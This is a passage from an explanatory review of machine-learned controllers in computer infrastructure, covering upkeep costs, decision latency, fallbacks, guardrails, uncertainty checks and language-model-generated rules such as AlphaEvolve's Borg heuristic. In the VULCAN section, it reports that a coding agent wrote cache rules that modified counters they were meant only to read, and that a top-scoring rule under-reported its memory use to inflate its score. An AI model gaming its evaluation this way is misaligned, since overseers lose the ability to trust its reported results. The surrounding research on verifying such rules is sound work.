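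### The cost of owning a model

Even a perfectly readable model needs data, retraining and people to maintain it. *Defining AI-Native Systems* describes how a 50-line heuristic turns into a pipeline that must collect inputs, train the model, track its versions, watch for changes in the workload, trigger retraining and serve predictions. Each part can fail. The paper argues that the gains rarely justify the extra work over the life of a system, but it measures neither the gains nor the work.

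Whether a model pays for itself depends on scale. Suppose it needs three engineers at a total cost of $900,000 a year and saves 1% of the hardware bill. It pays for itself only if that bill exceeds $90 million a year. This would explain why so many of the documented deployments come from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Huawei. Liu and colleagues add that the number of decisions a model serves before it needs replacing matters as much as how often it runs. They found no common accounting of lifetime costs for comparing learned schedulers with conventional ones.

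Test runs took more time and computing power than any other part of QO-Advisor, and they limited how many changes the system could approve. Its engineers also replaced their first learning software with a managed Microsoft service, partly because it was hard to keep the model's state reliable from one day to the next.

### Decisions too fast for a model

A cache may need to choose what to discard within nanoseconds, and a memory allocator may make thousands of decisions a second. Running even a small neural network often takes longer than the operation it is meant to improve, and collecting its inputs adds more time.

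Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cache miss adds 100 microseconds to a request and that a model avoids 3 misses in every 100 requests, saving an average of 3 microseconds per request. If the hand-written rule takes 0.1 microseconds to decide and the model takes 5, the model adds 4.9 microseconds to each request. It would make the system slower overall even if engineers could read the model and understand its decisions.

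The examples from Huawei, Compira and Microsoft all avoid the speed problem by having the model make decisions at most once every ten minutes. Learned caches and memory allocators, which need faster decisions, have also reached production, but the need for speed makes them harder to build.

### Scarce skills and the rewards of research

Engineers who apply machine learning to infrastructure need to know both fields well, and few people do. Choosing what the model should optimize is often the hard part. Compira's engineers have to choose a measure of success for each new service, partly in discussion with the customer. For a company that delivers TikTok videos, the obvious measure was TikTok's own quality score, but it arrived only once a day. The engineers therefore used download speeds and delays to build a substitute that tracked the score and was available immediately, which required more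 knowledge of networking than of neural networks.

Some of what engineers know has never been written down. *GenAI for Systems*, a survey of more than 275 papers, calls this the tacit knowledge problem and gives the example of compilers, whose settings reflect years of experience with the quirks of particular processors. A model may learn such knowledge from data without making it explicit, so the expertise stays scarce and the model's failures are harder to debug.

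Researchers also have reasons to stop before doing the work that operators need. Publications on AI for computer systems grew 23-fold between 2017 and 2025, according to the survey, which counted more than 7,800 papers. Researchers can publish a new model that beats a benchmark, but usually not years of work monitoring and retraining one. Lee and colleagues note that most learned query optimisers report performance over a whole workload, which can hide severe slowdowns in single queries. A research group can therefore publish good results for an optimiser that would fail Microsoft's release test.

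Methods that work in research can also do poorly in production. Earlier learned optimisers used elaborate neural representations of query plans, but Zhang and colleagues found these mostly ineffective on SCOPE, where a plain list of the rules that could affect a job worked better. The published systems also had far fewer options to choose from. Bao, which inspired QO-Advisor, chose among 48 combinations of settings, while SCOPE's 256 rules allow up to 2^256 combinations.

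### Whether opacity is the decisive barrier

Production deployments suggest that operators will accept some models they cannot interpret. Huawei let a neural network change live networks, and other companies use learned models inside caches and schedulers. In surveys, network staff named security and budgets as obstacles more often than difficulty in checking results.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that opacity makes a model harder to check, and operators accept the extra work when the gain is large enough and mistakes do little harm. Microsoft faced three obstacles: cost, explaining slowdowns, and catching them early. Limiting each change to one rule made slowdowns easier to trace and cut the cost by leaving fewer options to try. To catch slowdowns early, the team still needed test runs and a second model to judge the results. *GenAI for Systems* similarly concludes that adoption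 depends more on having the means to verify a model's output than on how capable the model is. This is a judgement based on reading papers, and the survey did not measure adoption.

The explanations are hard to separate because the same companies tend to have all the advantages. A large cloud provider can spread upkeep over more machines, hire people with both sets of skills, and run the tests that make up for not being able to read a model, so its willingness to deploy learned components fits almost any of the explanations. The explanations imply different outcomes in less common situations.

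| If the main barrier is | Operators should |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Accept a readable model and refuse an opaque one with the same performance, upkeep and limits on damage |
| Upkeep or scarce skills | Accept opaque models once a vendor maintains them |
| Decision latency | Adopt models for slow decisions and avoid them for fast ones, readable or not |
| The cost of failure | Adopt models where mistakes are cheap and reversible, readable or not |
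| Research incentives | Adopt more models after researchers start to report worst cases and running costs |

The evidence so far suggests that adoption is slow because of the harm failures can do and, less clearly, because of the work of maintaining learned systems. The documented models mostly make decisions that can be reversed and do little harm when wrong, and content-delivery companies have let Compira run a learning system for them. But Compira's parameters are readable, so this does not show that those companies would accept an opaque controller on the same terms.

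A direct test would offer the same operators a neural network controller and a controller built from a short set of rules, with the same measured performance, vendor support and limits on what each could do. If most chose the rules, the amount of performance they would give up to have them would measure how much opacity matters to them. Records of abandoned projects would also help if they included the reason the team stopped, such as an unexplained failure, a disappointing gain, a slow model or the loss of the only engineer who understood it.

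## Limiting the damage with fallbacks and guardrails

An operator does not need to understand a model whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as with Microsoft's QO-Advisor. Where mistakes would do more harm, engineers can try to reduce it with fallbacks and guardrails. A fallback is a simpler, trusted rule that takes over when the model seems unreliable. A guardrail is a fixed limit or check, outside the model, on what its decisions may do.

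In the break-even example, the model saved $20,000 a day and a failure cost $5 million, so it paid for itself only if it failed on fewer than 0.4% of days. Suppose a fallback cuts the cost of a failure to $100,000. The condition becomes

p × $100,000 < $20,000, that is, p < 0.2

or 20% a day. The trial needed to show this also becomes much shorter:

(1 − 0.2)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4

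Two weeks without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, compared with about 750 days before.

However, the trial measures only how often the model fails. The $100,000 is an assumption about the fallback, and two weeks without a failure provide no evidence for it, because the fallback never had to deal with one. If the fallback itself did not work in one failure out of 50, the average cost of a failure would be

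0.98 × $100,000 + 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $198,000

and the tolerable failure rate would drop to about 10%. Unnecessary switching costs money too. If the fallback ran a quarter of the time and saved nothing while it did, the daily saving would fall to $15,000 and the tolerable rate to 15%.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions

*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that check each prediction before acting on it. Because nobody can know in advance whether a prediction is right, these systems use uncertainty as a substitute, a number that tends to be higher when the model is wrong.

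1. The model makes a prediction.
2. An estimator calculates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system uses the prediction.
4. Otherwise the system ignores it and turns to a fallback, such as a hand-written rule, a simulator or a person.

The general idea is called selective prediction, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies it to machine learning more broadly. Rotman and colleagues had already tried a similar switch on Pensieve, a video controller. Gohil and colleagues compared three kinds of estimator on different tasks.

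The first is a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each parameter, each with a probability, instead of a single value. The system draws a set of values and runs the network many times, then uses the average answer as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The answers tend to agree on inputs like the training data and spread out on unfamiliar ones. Repeated runs are slow. A faster version calculates the spread in one run but needs more memory. Engineers have to replace the existing model to use either version.

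Conformal prediction works with any model. Engineers set aside some data that the model does not train on and record the size of the model's error on each example. For a new input, each of these examples gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input:

weight = e^(−distance ÷ τ)

The constant τ controls how fast the weight shrinks. The method then finds the error size *q* that 90% of the weighted errors stay within, and extends the prediction by *q* in both directions to form a range. Suppose a model predicts a delay of 60 milliseconds. If *q* is 4 milliseconds, the range is 56 to 64 milliseconds, a width of 13% of the prediction. If *q* is 6, the width is 20%.

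In its standard form, the method guarantees that the range will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. But the guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data, so it doesn't hold under distribution shift, when an operator most needs the warning.

The third method measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data. Gohil and colleagues set the threshold at the distance that 90% of the training examples stay within, so the check would reject the other 10%. It can also miss unfamiliar inputs. If a model were trained only on very small and very large jobs, a medium-sized job would lie near the centre even though the training data contained nothing like it.

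| | Bayesian network | Conformal prediction | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per estimate | Milliseconds to seconds | Milliseconds | Microseconds |
| Memory | Megabytes | Kilobytes to megabytes | Bytes |
| Works with an existing model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs separate data | No | Yes, 10–20% | No |
| Same unit as the prediction | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row affects how engineers choose the threshold. They may know that an error of 5 milliseconds is tolerable, but they have no such intuition about a distance in a high-dimensional space, so they have to rely on a percentile.

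### Three case studies

The case studies used real data or real machines, but none of the systems ran in production.

The first returned to predicting memory bandwidth on Google's servers, where models had failed on an unfamiliar server type, Amber. Server designers need these predictions because too little bandwidth slows the processors. The Bayesian network's average uncertainty was 1.2 gigabytes per second on the four familiar types and 15.6 on Amber. When the network was trained on only two types, its average uncertainty was 1.9 and 3.4 on the two unfamiliar types it predicted well, and 15.0 on Amber. A threshold of 10 gigabytes per second would have separated Amber's averages from the others. But Amber was the only type on which the network failed badly, and averages don't show whether the threshold would catch each bad prediction.

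The network gives this warning, but its average error on familiar servers was 8.7%, slightly higher than that of the worst earlier model. It answers in less than a minute, while the alternative, a detailed simulator, takes hours. If the network is too uncertain about a design, the designer can run the simulator or drop the design.

The second case study tested Sinan, a learned controller that decides once a second how much processor capacity each part of an online service gets. Gohil and colleagues ran it on seven machines with a social-network application and added 50 simulated users every two minutes. Sinan had trained on loads of up to 150 users, and up to that load it missed almost no response-time targets. It missed 5% of them at 200 users and more than 22% at 450. With more users, each request had to return more posts, so it took longer than requests in the training data.

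The fallback was a rule based on Amazon's advice for autoscaling. It added 10% capacity when processor use was between 60% and 70%, added 30% above that, and removed capacity below 40%. It ran continuously alongside Sinan, so its decision was ready whenever the system rejected Sinan's. With conformal prediction as the check, the system missed 2–11% (apparently percentage points) fewer targets than Sinan alone while using similar processor capacity. A Bayesian network did better, at 4–16%, but would have required replacing Sinan's model. A more cautious hand-written rule missed the fewest targets but used up to three times as much capacity.

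Gohil and colleagues rejected a prediction if its range was wider than 15% of the predicted delay, or about 10 milliseconds. They also tried thresholds from 5% to 25%. At higher thresholds, the model was used more often, which led to more missed targets under unfamiliar load. An operator can't tune the threshold this way for conditions that haven't occurred yet, so they have to decide how large an error the service can tolerate.

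In *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems*, Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues tried to speed up the Bayesian version. The network needs 31 milliseconds per prediction, so it can compare only about 32 possible allocations in a second. They put a decision tree in front of it, which imitates the network and takes 0.27 milliseconds per prediction. The network takes over when the tree is uncertain, and the Amazon-style rule takes over when the network is uncertain too. The tree made 87–96% of the decisions, and the share of missed targets stayed within 0.5% of the network's.

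The third case study left much less time for each decision. Heimdall is a neural network that predicts whether a solid-state drive will be slow to answer a request, which can happen while the drive reorganises its data. If it predicts a slow answer, Heimdall sends the request to a second drive. The drives usually answer in about 100 microseconds, but a Bayesian network took 238 microseconds to decide whether to accept a prediction, and conformal prediction took about 500 with 1,000 stored examples. Conformal prediction was faster with only 100 examples, but it rejected 99.84% of the predictions. The distance check took 7 microseconds.

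As a fallback, the system sent an uncertain request to both drives and used whichever answer came first. Gohil and colleagues replayed recorded requests from Alibaba, Microsoft and Tencent on two real drives, at higher intensity than originally recorded. They tried two ways of measuring distance.

| Distance measure | Requests sent to both drives | Cut in average delay | Cut in the delay that 99.9% of requests stay under |
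|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (straight line) | 5.22% | 12% | 56% |
| Mahalanobis (adjusts for how the inputs vary together) | 17.25% | 18% | 57% |

They prefer the Euclidean measure because it duplicates far fewer requests. Some of the gain may come from the duplication alone. The experiment had no baseline that sent a random 5% of requests to both drives, which would have shown how much the uncertainty check adds.

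### Rules inside the operating system

Uncertainty checks don't require anyone to specify what a bad decision looks like. Guardrails usually do. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose a standard way to write them for learned controllers in the kernel, the core of an operating system. A guardrail has three parts:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
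|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When to check | Once a second |
| Rule | What should be true | At most 5% of accesses that the model predicted would be fast turn out to be slow |
| Action | What to do if it isn't | Switch off the model and use the default Linux policy |

The example is for LinnOS, an earlier model that does much the same job as Heimdall. Its developers would need to add only a few lines of code to record the error rate and check whether the model is still switched on. The kernel would run the guardrail as a small monitoring program.

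Operators can set rules for a model's inputs, its outputs or the results of using it without understanding how the model works. An input rule might require that the data still resemble the training data. An output rule might prevent the model from allocating more memory than the machine has. A rule about results might require a learned cache to perform better than one that discards items at random, or require the model to save more time than it takes to run.

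When a rule is broken, the system can log the event, replace the model with a fallback, request retraining, or lower the priority of other programs to free up resources. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could trigger constant retraining, so developers have to protect retraining requests from abuse.

In a preliminary test, average delays fell after the guardrail switched LinnOS off. But the rule detects a problem only after it has slowed some requests. If the checks are one second apart, a drive that handles 10,000 requests a second can handle 10,000 between checks. This delay in detection may be acceptable for slow reads, but the system should check for an illegal memory allocation before acting on the model's decision. The example also doesn't specify when to switch the model back on. Engineers can't score new predictions while the model is off unless they keep it running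 in shadow mode.

### What happens without the limits

*HELIOS* (Ding and Wang, 2026) measures the effect of removing guardrails. The system decides where to run 200 services on machines rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A language model wrote candidate programs in advance, and the best one, about 40 lines of Python, makes the decisions without calling it. All results come from a simulator that uses recorded workloads and real prices from July 2026.

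Much of the saving comes from spot machines, which cloud providers rent out at a large discount but can take back at any time. HELIOS has five guardrails:

1. A service may run only on a machine with enough room for its reserved capacity.
2. Premium services, about 30% of the total, may not run on spot machines.
3. At most 5% of the services may move in any five-minute step.
4. A service must stay where it is for at least 30 minutes before it can move, and for 30 minutes afterwards.
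5. The system drops or corrects invalid proposals, and if the program crashes, it treats this as no proposal.

Ding and Wang then made spot machine interruptions more frequent, as might happen when cloud capacity becomes scarce. The table shows costs over three days and how often premium services were down or short of capacity.

| Interruptions | Cost with guardrails | Premium failures with guardrails | Cost without | Premium failures without |
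|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

Removing the guardrails cut the bill by 70% in normal conditions with almost no effect on reliability. At four times the normal rate, the guardrails still did not seem worth their cost. At ten times, the premium services were down nearly all the time without them. There may be a performance cliff between those two rates, but Ding and Wang did not test any rates in between.

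Interruptions alone can't account for the collapse. At ten times the normal rate, a Microsoft spot machine in the simulation still lasts about 17 hours on average, and a service recovers from an interruption in about ten minutes. Ding and Wang blame the program's rule for moving services, which kept moving them once the guardrails were gone. Each move takes a service down for another ten minutes. They removed all five guardrails together, so the experiment does not show which of them prevented the collapse. The program was short and readable, so opacity did not cause the collapse.

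A break-even calculation with these figures favours keeping the guardrails. Ding and Wang put the cost of a premium service failing at $5 per five minutes. With about 60 premium services, a shortage that causes ten times the normal interruptions costs about $84,000 a day without guardrails. Removing the guardrails saves about $170 on a normal day, so doing so saves money overall only if such shortages occur on fewer than about one day in 500.

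### How often the limits trigger

HELIOS used its language model only before the system started. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) instead had language models directly control HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among servers, while it ran. Every ten seconds, the language model read each server's error rate and could change that server's share of the traffic or take it out of service. The load balancer was real, but the servers, traffic and faults were artificial. About a third of the servers failed on 5% of requests throughout each ten-minute run.

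The guardrails allowed at most three actions per step, and only one of them could take a server out of service. They also limited each change in a server's weight, which sets its share of traffic on a scale of 1 to 100, to 50 points. In 224 runs with 15 models, at least one limit triggered on 1.63% of steps. The rate rose from 0.56% with three servers to 2.38% with nine, partly because the models' proposed actions would have removed several faulty servers at once.

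Models above a certain size typically cut errors by about 88% compared with ordinary load balancing, which did not react to errors. A simple rule that removes any server with errors would have been a stronger baseline, since healthy servers in this test never produced any. The remaining servers also had to carry more traffic, and 95th-percentile latency rose from 15.6 to 40.4 milliseconds with the larger models.

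Chauhan and Pendyala say the guardrails make the less reliable models safe enough to deploy. The benchmark cannot confirm this because every run had them enabled. Even with them, users in the worst run received nearly eight times as many errors as they would have if the model had done nothing.

### Confident mistakes

An uncertainty check fails when a model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is below the check's threshold. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes reliable uncertainty estimates as an open research problem. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are bad, and the check catches 90% of the bad ones while rejecting 5% of the good ones. Ten bad decisions get through, and 495 good ones are rejected. Lowering the threshold would catch more bad decisions but also reject more good ones, losing more of the model's advantage over the fallback.

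The missed decisions may also be the most damaging. LENS, the search tool for language-model controllers, found severe failures on inputs close to the training data, where a distance check is least likely to flag them. Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the harm from wrong predictions without preventing them or explaining why they occur, so engineers still have to debug a model they cannot interpret.

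### Failures that no rule covers

A guardrail prevents only what its rule describes. During its search for a good program, HELIOS tried one that moved services off lightly used machines, a standard way to save money. But the system reserves enough capacity for near-peak demand, so almost every machine looked lightly used, and the program kept moving services. It made 2,052 moves in two simulated days, and services failed 61% of the time. All five guardrails were active, but although they limited the number of moves, none had a rule against pointless ones.

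A mathematical guarantee has the same limitation. Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling*, study a learned controller that sets the price and number of GPUs in a cloud service. Some customers leave when the queue gets long, but others keep submitting jobs however long they have to wait. The queue can shrink from a very high level only if

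jobs per minute from customers who never leave < GPUs × jobs per minute per GPU

If those customers submit 80 jobs a minute and a GPU completes two, the service needs more than 40 GPUs. The guardrail blocks combinations of price and capacity that violate this condition. Yan and colleagues prove that the guardrail works in their model, where customers respond immediately to prices and delays and jobs arrive in a smooth flow. They note that the guarantee does not cover customers who respond late, and that random arrivals would need a different guarantee.

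Engineers can add a rule after each new failure, as ReGuard does with the failures its search finds, but they have to notice the failure first. ACM SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article about the project that includes the kernel guardrails, points out that a wrong decision deep in an operating system can be catastrophic and, unlike many chatbot mistakes, hard to detect. The project therefore also trains controllers with formal verification.

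### Switching back and forth

Guardrails can interfere with one another. Saxena and colleagues warn that fixing one violation may cause another, so the system swings between them. For example, one rule might switch off a learned memory manager because it uses too much processor time. If the default manager then breaks a rule about delays, the system switches back to the learned one.

Such swings were common in the HAProxy benchmark, where the language model repeatedly switched at least one server back and forth in 80.4% of runs. At some point in 149 runs, it had taken out all the faulty servers and no healthy ones, but in 83 of those it had undone the decision by the end. This is probably because a server without traffic produces no errors and so appears to have recovered. The limits on each step didn't prevent this, because each action was allowed on its own.

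The usual remedy is to require a minimum time between switches, as HELIOS does with its 30-minute rule, or to require stronger evidence for returning to the model than for leaving it. Both keep the fallback in use longer than necessary after a false alarm. If the fallback is much worse than the model in normal conditions, frequent false alarms can cancel most of the savings.

### When the fallback fails

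*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), by an Amazon engineer, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks. A bad fallback can take years to cause trouble and can then do more harm than the original problem. Code that runs only in emergencies may also have faults that nobody has noticed. Sinan's fallback is less exposed to this risk because it calculates a decision every second, although the system rarely acts on it under familiar load.

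A fallback that works as designed can still be the wrong rule for the conditions. Hand-written rules can degrade in unfamiliar conditions too, although Gohil and colleagues justify them in their slides partly on the grounds that their accuracy does not degrade on unfamiliar data as a model's does. The congestion controller BBR, for example, collapsed under heavy random packet loss while learned controllers kept working, so switching to it as a fallback would have made matters worse. Before relying on a fallback, engineers therefore need to test it in the conditions that would trigger it.

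A fallback may also take over too late to prevent damage. Cutting a service's capacity may cause no visible delay at first, while a queue builds up. By the time the fallback takes over, the queue is long, and it drains slowly even after the capacity returns. The $100,000 in the break-even example has to include the damage during that recovery.

Some fallbacks also need extra capacity. Sending 5% of storage requests to both drives adds little load. But if a change in traffic made every request look unfamiliar, the system would duplicate them all, possibly when the drives were already overloaded. A guardrail could limit the share of duplicates, but the system would then need another way to handle the remaining uncertain requests.

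Operators can find some of these faults by running the fallback on purpose. Running it for one hour a week would cost about 0.6% of the model's savings, or roughly $830 a week in the break-even example. This would reveal broken code and missing inputs, but engineers would have to create an emergency on a test system to learn how the fallback performs in one.

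## Replacing the neural network with readable code

With fallbacks and guardrails, the opaque model still makes the decisions most of the time. Engineers can instead use machine learning only to find a decision rule, then run that rule as ordinary code. HELIOS took this approach with a placement program that a language model generated.

### Turning a network into decision trees

NVIDIA makes network cards that can run a congestion controller themselves. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) set out to run RL-CC, a neural network that had learned by trial and error, on these cards. A packet's round trip in a datacenter network takes about 10 microseconds, so they allowed the controller roughly 2 microseconds per decision. Even a shrunken version of the neural network took 450 microseconds, and a simpler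 one took 17.

They got below the limit through distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a complex one:

1. Train the neural network in a simulator until it performs well.
2. Run it and record each input together with the network's output.
3. Fit a small decision tree to these outputs.
4. Fit another tree to the errors that remain, and repeat. The final controller has up to ten trees, each with at most four questions in a row.

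The controller adds up the trees' outputs, and engineers can write the whole calculation as if-else statements. Each decision takes 0.9 microseconds. When 64 connections sent data to one receiver, the trees delivered 86% of what the link could carry, while both neural networks delivered about a third because they reacted too late.

Trustee also imitates a network with a tree, but only to explain the network. RL-CC's trees replace the network, so engineers can read the controller that actually runs. They may still struggle to follow it, because ten trees with up to 16 outcomes each allow up to 16^10 combinations, about a trillion, though many of these cannot occur. A single small tree would have been easier to follow, but it did not perform well.

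To explain RL-CC's behaviour, Fuhrer and colleagues treated it as a black box and observed its outputs for nine combinations of past and present network conditions. They found, for example, that it cuts its rate by 8% when an underused link reaches the target delay. They think it does this because other connections are probably speeding up too.

### Searching for a program with a language model

A language model can also write the rule directly. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's system for this. It works as follows:

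1. Engineers supply a working program, mark the part that may change, and write a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks an earlier version and shows it to a language model, along with other good versions and their scores.
3. The language model proposes an edit, usually as lines to find and lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program. It starts with small or easy tests, so that it can drop bad versions cheaply.
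5. It stores the program with its score and returns to step 2. It keeps a varied collection, because always editing the current best version can lead to a dead end.

Thousands of proposals are usually enough. The language model isn't used once the winning program is in production, so the program can be as fast as a hand-written rule. But the score covers only the test cases engineers supply, so failures outside those cases don't affect the search. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation.

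### The Borg rule

Borg assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processor cores are free, those cores are stranded, because no further job can use them. An early version of AlphaEvolve found a rule that reduces this waste. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule is

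score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The table shows the scores for an invented job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 cores, 144 GB |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
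| 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.6 | 1 core, 48 GB |

The terms *m/c* and *c/m* add up to 2 when the two shares are equal and to more when they differ. The rule therefore avoids the last machine, where the job would leave 48 GB of memory but only one core free. The terms *c* and *m* favour machines with plenty of room.

An engineer can also work out what the rule does with jobs that no test included. If a job needs a lot of processing and hardly any memory, c/m outweighs the other terms. It equals

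(cores needed ÷ memory needed) × (free memory ÷ free cores)

Only the second factor differs between machines, so the job goes to the machine with the least free memory per free core. That makes sense, because this machine's cores are the most likely to be stranded. An engineer could also see from the formula that a job requesting no memory would cause a division by zero, and would know to check that Borg never scores such a job.

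Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator that used past snapshots of Google's workloads, then tested the best one on recent data not used in the search. After Google deployed the rule everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in production for over a year.

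Novikov and colleagues say the team chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They call these qualities essential for such a critical system. They publish no results for the reinforcement-learning alternative, so outsiders cannot tell how much better the code performed. Because the code also performed better, the case does not show whether Google would have given up any efficiency for readability. A bad score does limited harm here, since Borg has already excluded the machines that cannot run the job.

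Google has since used the method more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report, mentions new rules for caches and for how the Spanner database reorganises stored data. The Spanner rules reduced the data written to storage per request by 20%.

### What a code interface can guarantee

Code from a language model can contain faults that ordinary tests miss. In *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), a coding agent with full access to a cache simulator wrote ten cache rules. Four changed internal counters that they should only have read, and one contained a memory error that no test triggered. In a separate search, the best-scoring rule under-reported its memory use, which inflated its score by letting the cache hold more than it should have.

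*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, an earlier system from the same group that restricts what the language model may write. Engineers provide a template with one function for the model to fill in, a checker that rejects invalid code, and an evaluator that scores the rest. For a web cache, the function scores each stored object, and the cache discards the object with the lowest score. Eight searches, each on a different recording of requests, cost about $7 in total. Each produced a rule that matched or beat 14 established rules on that search's recording.

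PolicySmith also generated congestion controllers for Linux. Here the checker was the verifier that Linux applies to small programs before they may run inside the kernel. Of 100 generated controllers, 63 passed on the first attempt and 19 more passed after the language model received the error messages. The controllers that passed were safe to run, but some performed poorly. On an emulated test link, they used from 23% to 98% of the bandwidth.

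Vulcan has two standard interfaces. A VALUE function takes measurements and returns one number, such as how many copies of a service to run. A RANK function scores the members of a group, such as the objects in a cache. Engineers write the trusted code that collects the measurements, keeps any history and carries out the decision. The language model writes the VALUE or RANK function in Anvil, a small language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops. Every valid Anvil program eventually finishes and has no memory errors or leaks, provided the same is true of the trusted functions it calls.

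The guarantees do not cover performance. One search began with a rule that was safe in all three respects but useless, because it gave every page of memory a score of 0 and so never moved any data to faster memory.

The restrictions don't have to make the rules worse. Dwivedula and colleagues tested Vulcan on deciding when to run a job on cheap but interruptible spot machines. Its rule saved 1.7 times as much as the best rule from an unrestricted search of the same length, perhaps because Vulcan had fewer programs to search through. When the job could also move between regions, Vulcan's rule saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search's. Vulcan's cache rules were the best in only 2 of 32 settings and among the top three in 13.

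### Searching for inputs that defeat the rule

Microsoft's *Robusta* tries to find and repair a rule's failures on unusual workloads during the search. MetaOpt, the tool for calculating a rule's worst case, finds inputs on which the rule falls far short of the optimum. (MetaEase does this from the rule's code.) XPlain then identifies regions of such inputs and explains why the rule does badly there. A language model turns the explanation into suggestions, which a search like AlphaEvolve's uses to write better rules. The model is given explanations rather than a list of bad inputs because a long list could overload its prompt. Robusta can also design a separate rule for each region.

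Microsoft describes the resulting rules as "guaranteed to perform well in practice", but it lists measuring a new rule's gap from the optimum as an unsolved problem. A change that improves performance on one group of inputs could worsen it on another, and without that measurement nobody would know how bad the new worst case was. To measure the gap, Microsoft would need language models to describe each new rule mathematically for MetaOpt, or a version of MetaEase that can handle larger problems.

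### Readable rules that experts struggled to interpret

Assigning jobs to machines resembles bin packing, which means fitting items of different sizes into as few equal bins as possible. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, produced rules for this problem, and its developers said its programs tended to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested this claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* by trying to understand the rules.

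One rule, c12, could be understood from its code. It is a list of thresholds for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. It puts an item in a bin if that leaves no more than 7 units free, and otherwise in the first bin that would have more than 21 left. It avoids leaving between 7 and 21 units because hardly any item would be small enough to fill that space. Ten lines of the code had no useful effect.

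Another rule, c14, was shorter but much harder to understand. It scores each bin with a formula, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not tell from the code how this would affect decisions, so they ran the rule on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of a standard rule that picks the emptiest bin already in use. Unless an item fits a bin exactly, c14 usually opens a new bin when the existing ones would have less than about 20 units left, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that a black box would have required the same kind of analysis. If interpretability means being able to predict a model's results, c14 is not interpretable, even though its code is readable.

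Both rules also did badly in unfamiliar conditions. c12 needed about 2% fewer bins than BestFit (which puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room) when there were 500 items, but more bins when there were fewer than 90. On one other distribution of item sizes, c14 did so badly that its results did not fit on the researchers' graph.

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a rule with two adjustable thresholds. After tuning, it beat c12 by 0.71% and c14 by 0.12%, and they could retune it for other item sizes within minutes on a laptop. The rule still does badly when there are few items, but its results show that c14 did not need to be so obscure to perform well. Engineers can also make a search favour simplicity. In AlphaEvolve, for instance, a language model can grade how simple each program is, and the system can add that grade to the program's score.

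### A proven rule that stalled

In hot steel rolling, a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for a simulated mill. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The best controller scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one.

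They then tried 42 unfamiliar scenarios, such as thicker slabs and thinner targets. The best controller failed to finish five of them, while the hand-written one failed to finish only two. In one case the target thickness was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm, so 3.400015 mm remained. The mill could remove at most 3.4 mm in one pass. The code checks whether the remainder is within this limit, and it was over by 0.000015 mm. The controller therefore skipped its finishing step and used a formula for gentle reductions:

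5.400015 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.51 mm

It rounded this to 0.5 mm. But the simulated mill ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated the same request until the run ended.

This is a steep performance cliff in readable code, where 15 nanometres made the difference between finishing in one pass and never finishing. Once Siboni and colleagues had seen the failure, they could trace it to a single comparison. To catch the error beforehand, someone reading the controller would also have needed to know about the mill's 1 mm minimum, which is not in the controller's code. The language model wrote the faulty comparison even though it had been given the simulator's source code.

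Siboni and colleagues also used an automated prover to check 174 controllers, including this one. It proved that, for every input within the specified ranges, none of them would remove too much steel, exceed the mill's limit for a pass or request a negative reduction. Checking a controller typically took a twentieth of a second. But a controller that stalls still meets all these requirements, so the prover did not detect the fault. It would have done so if the researchers had also required the controller to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass.

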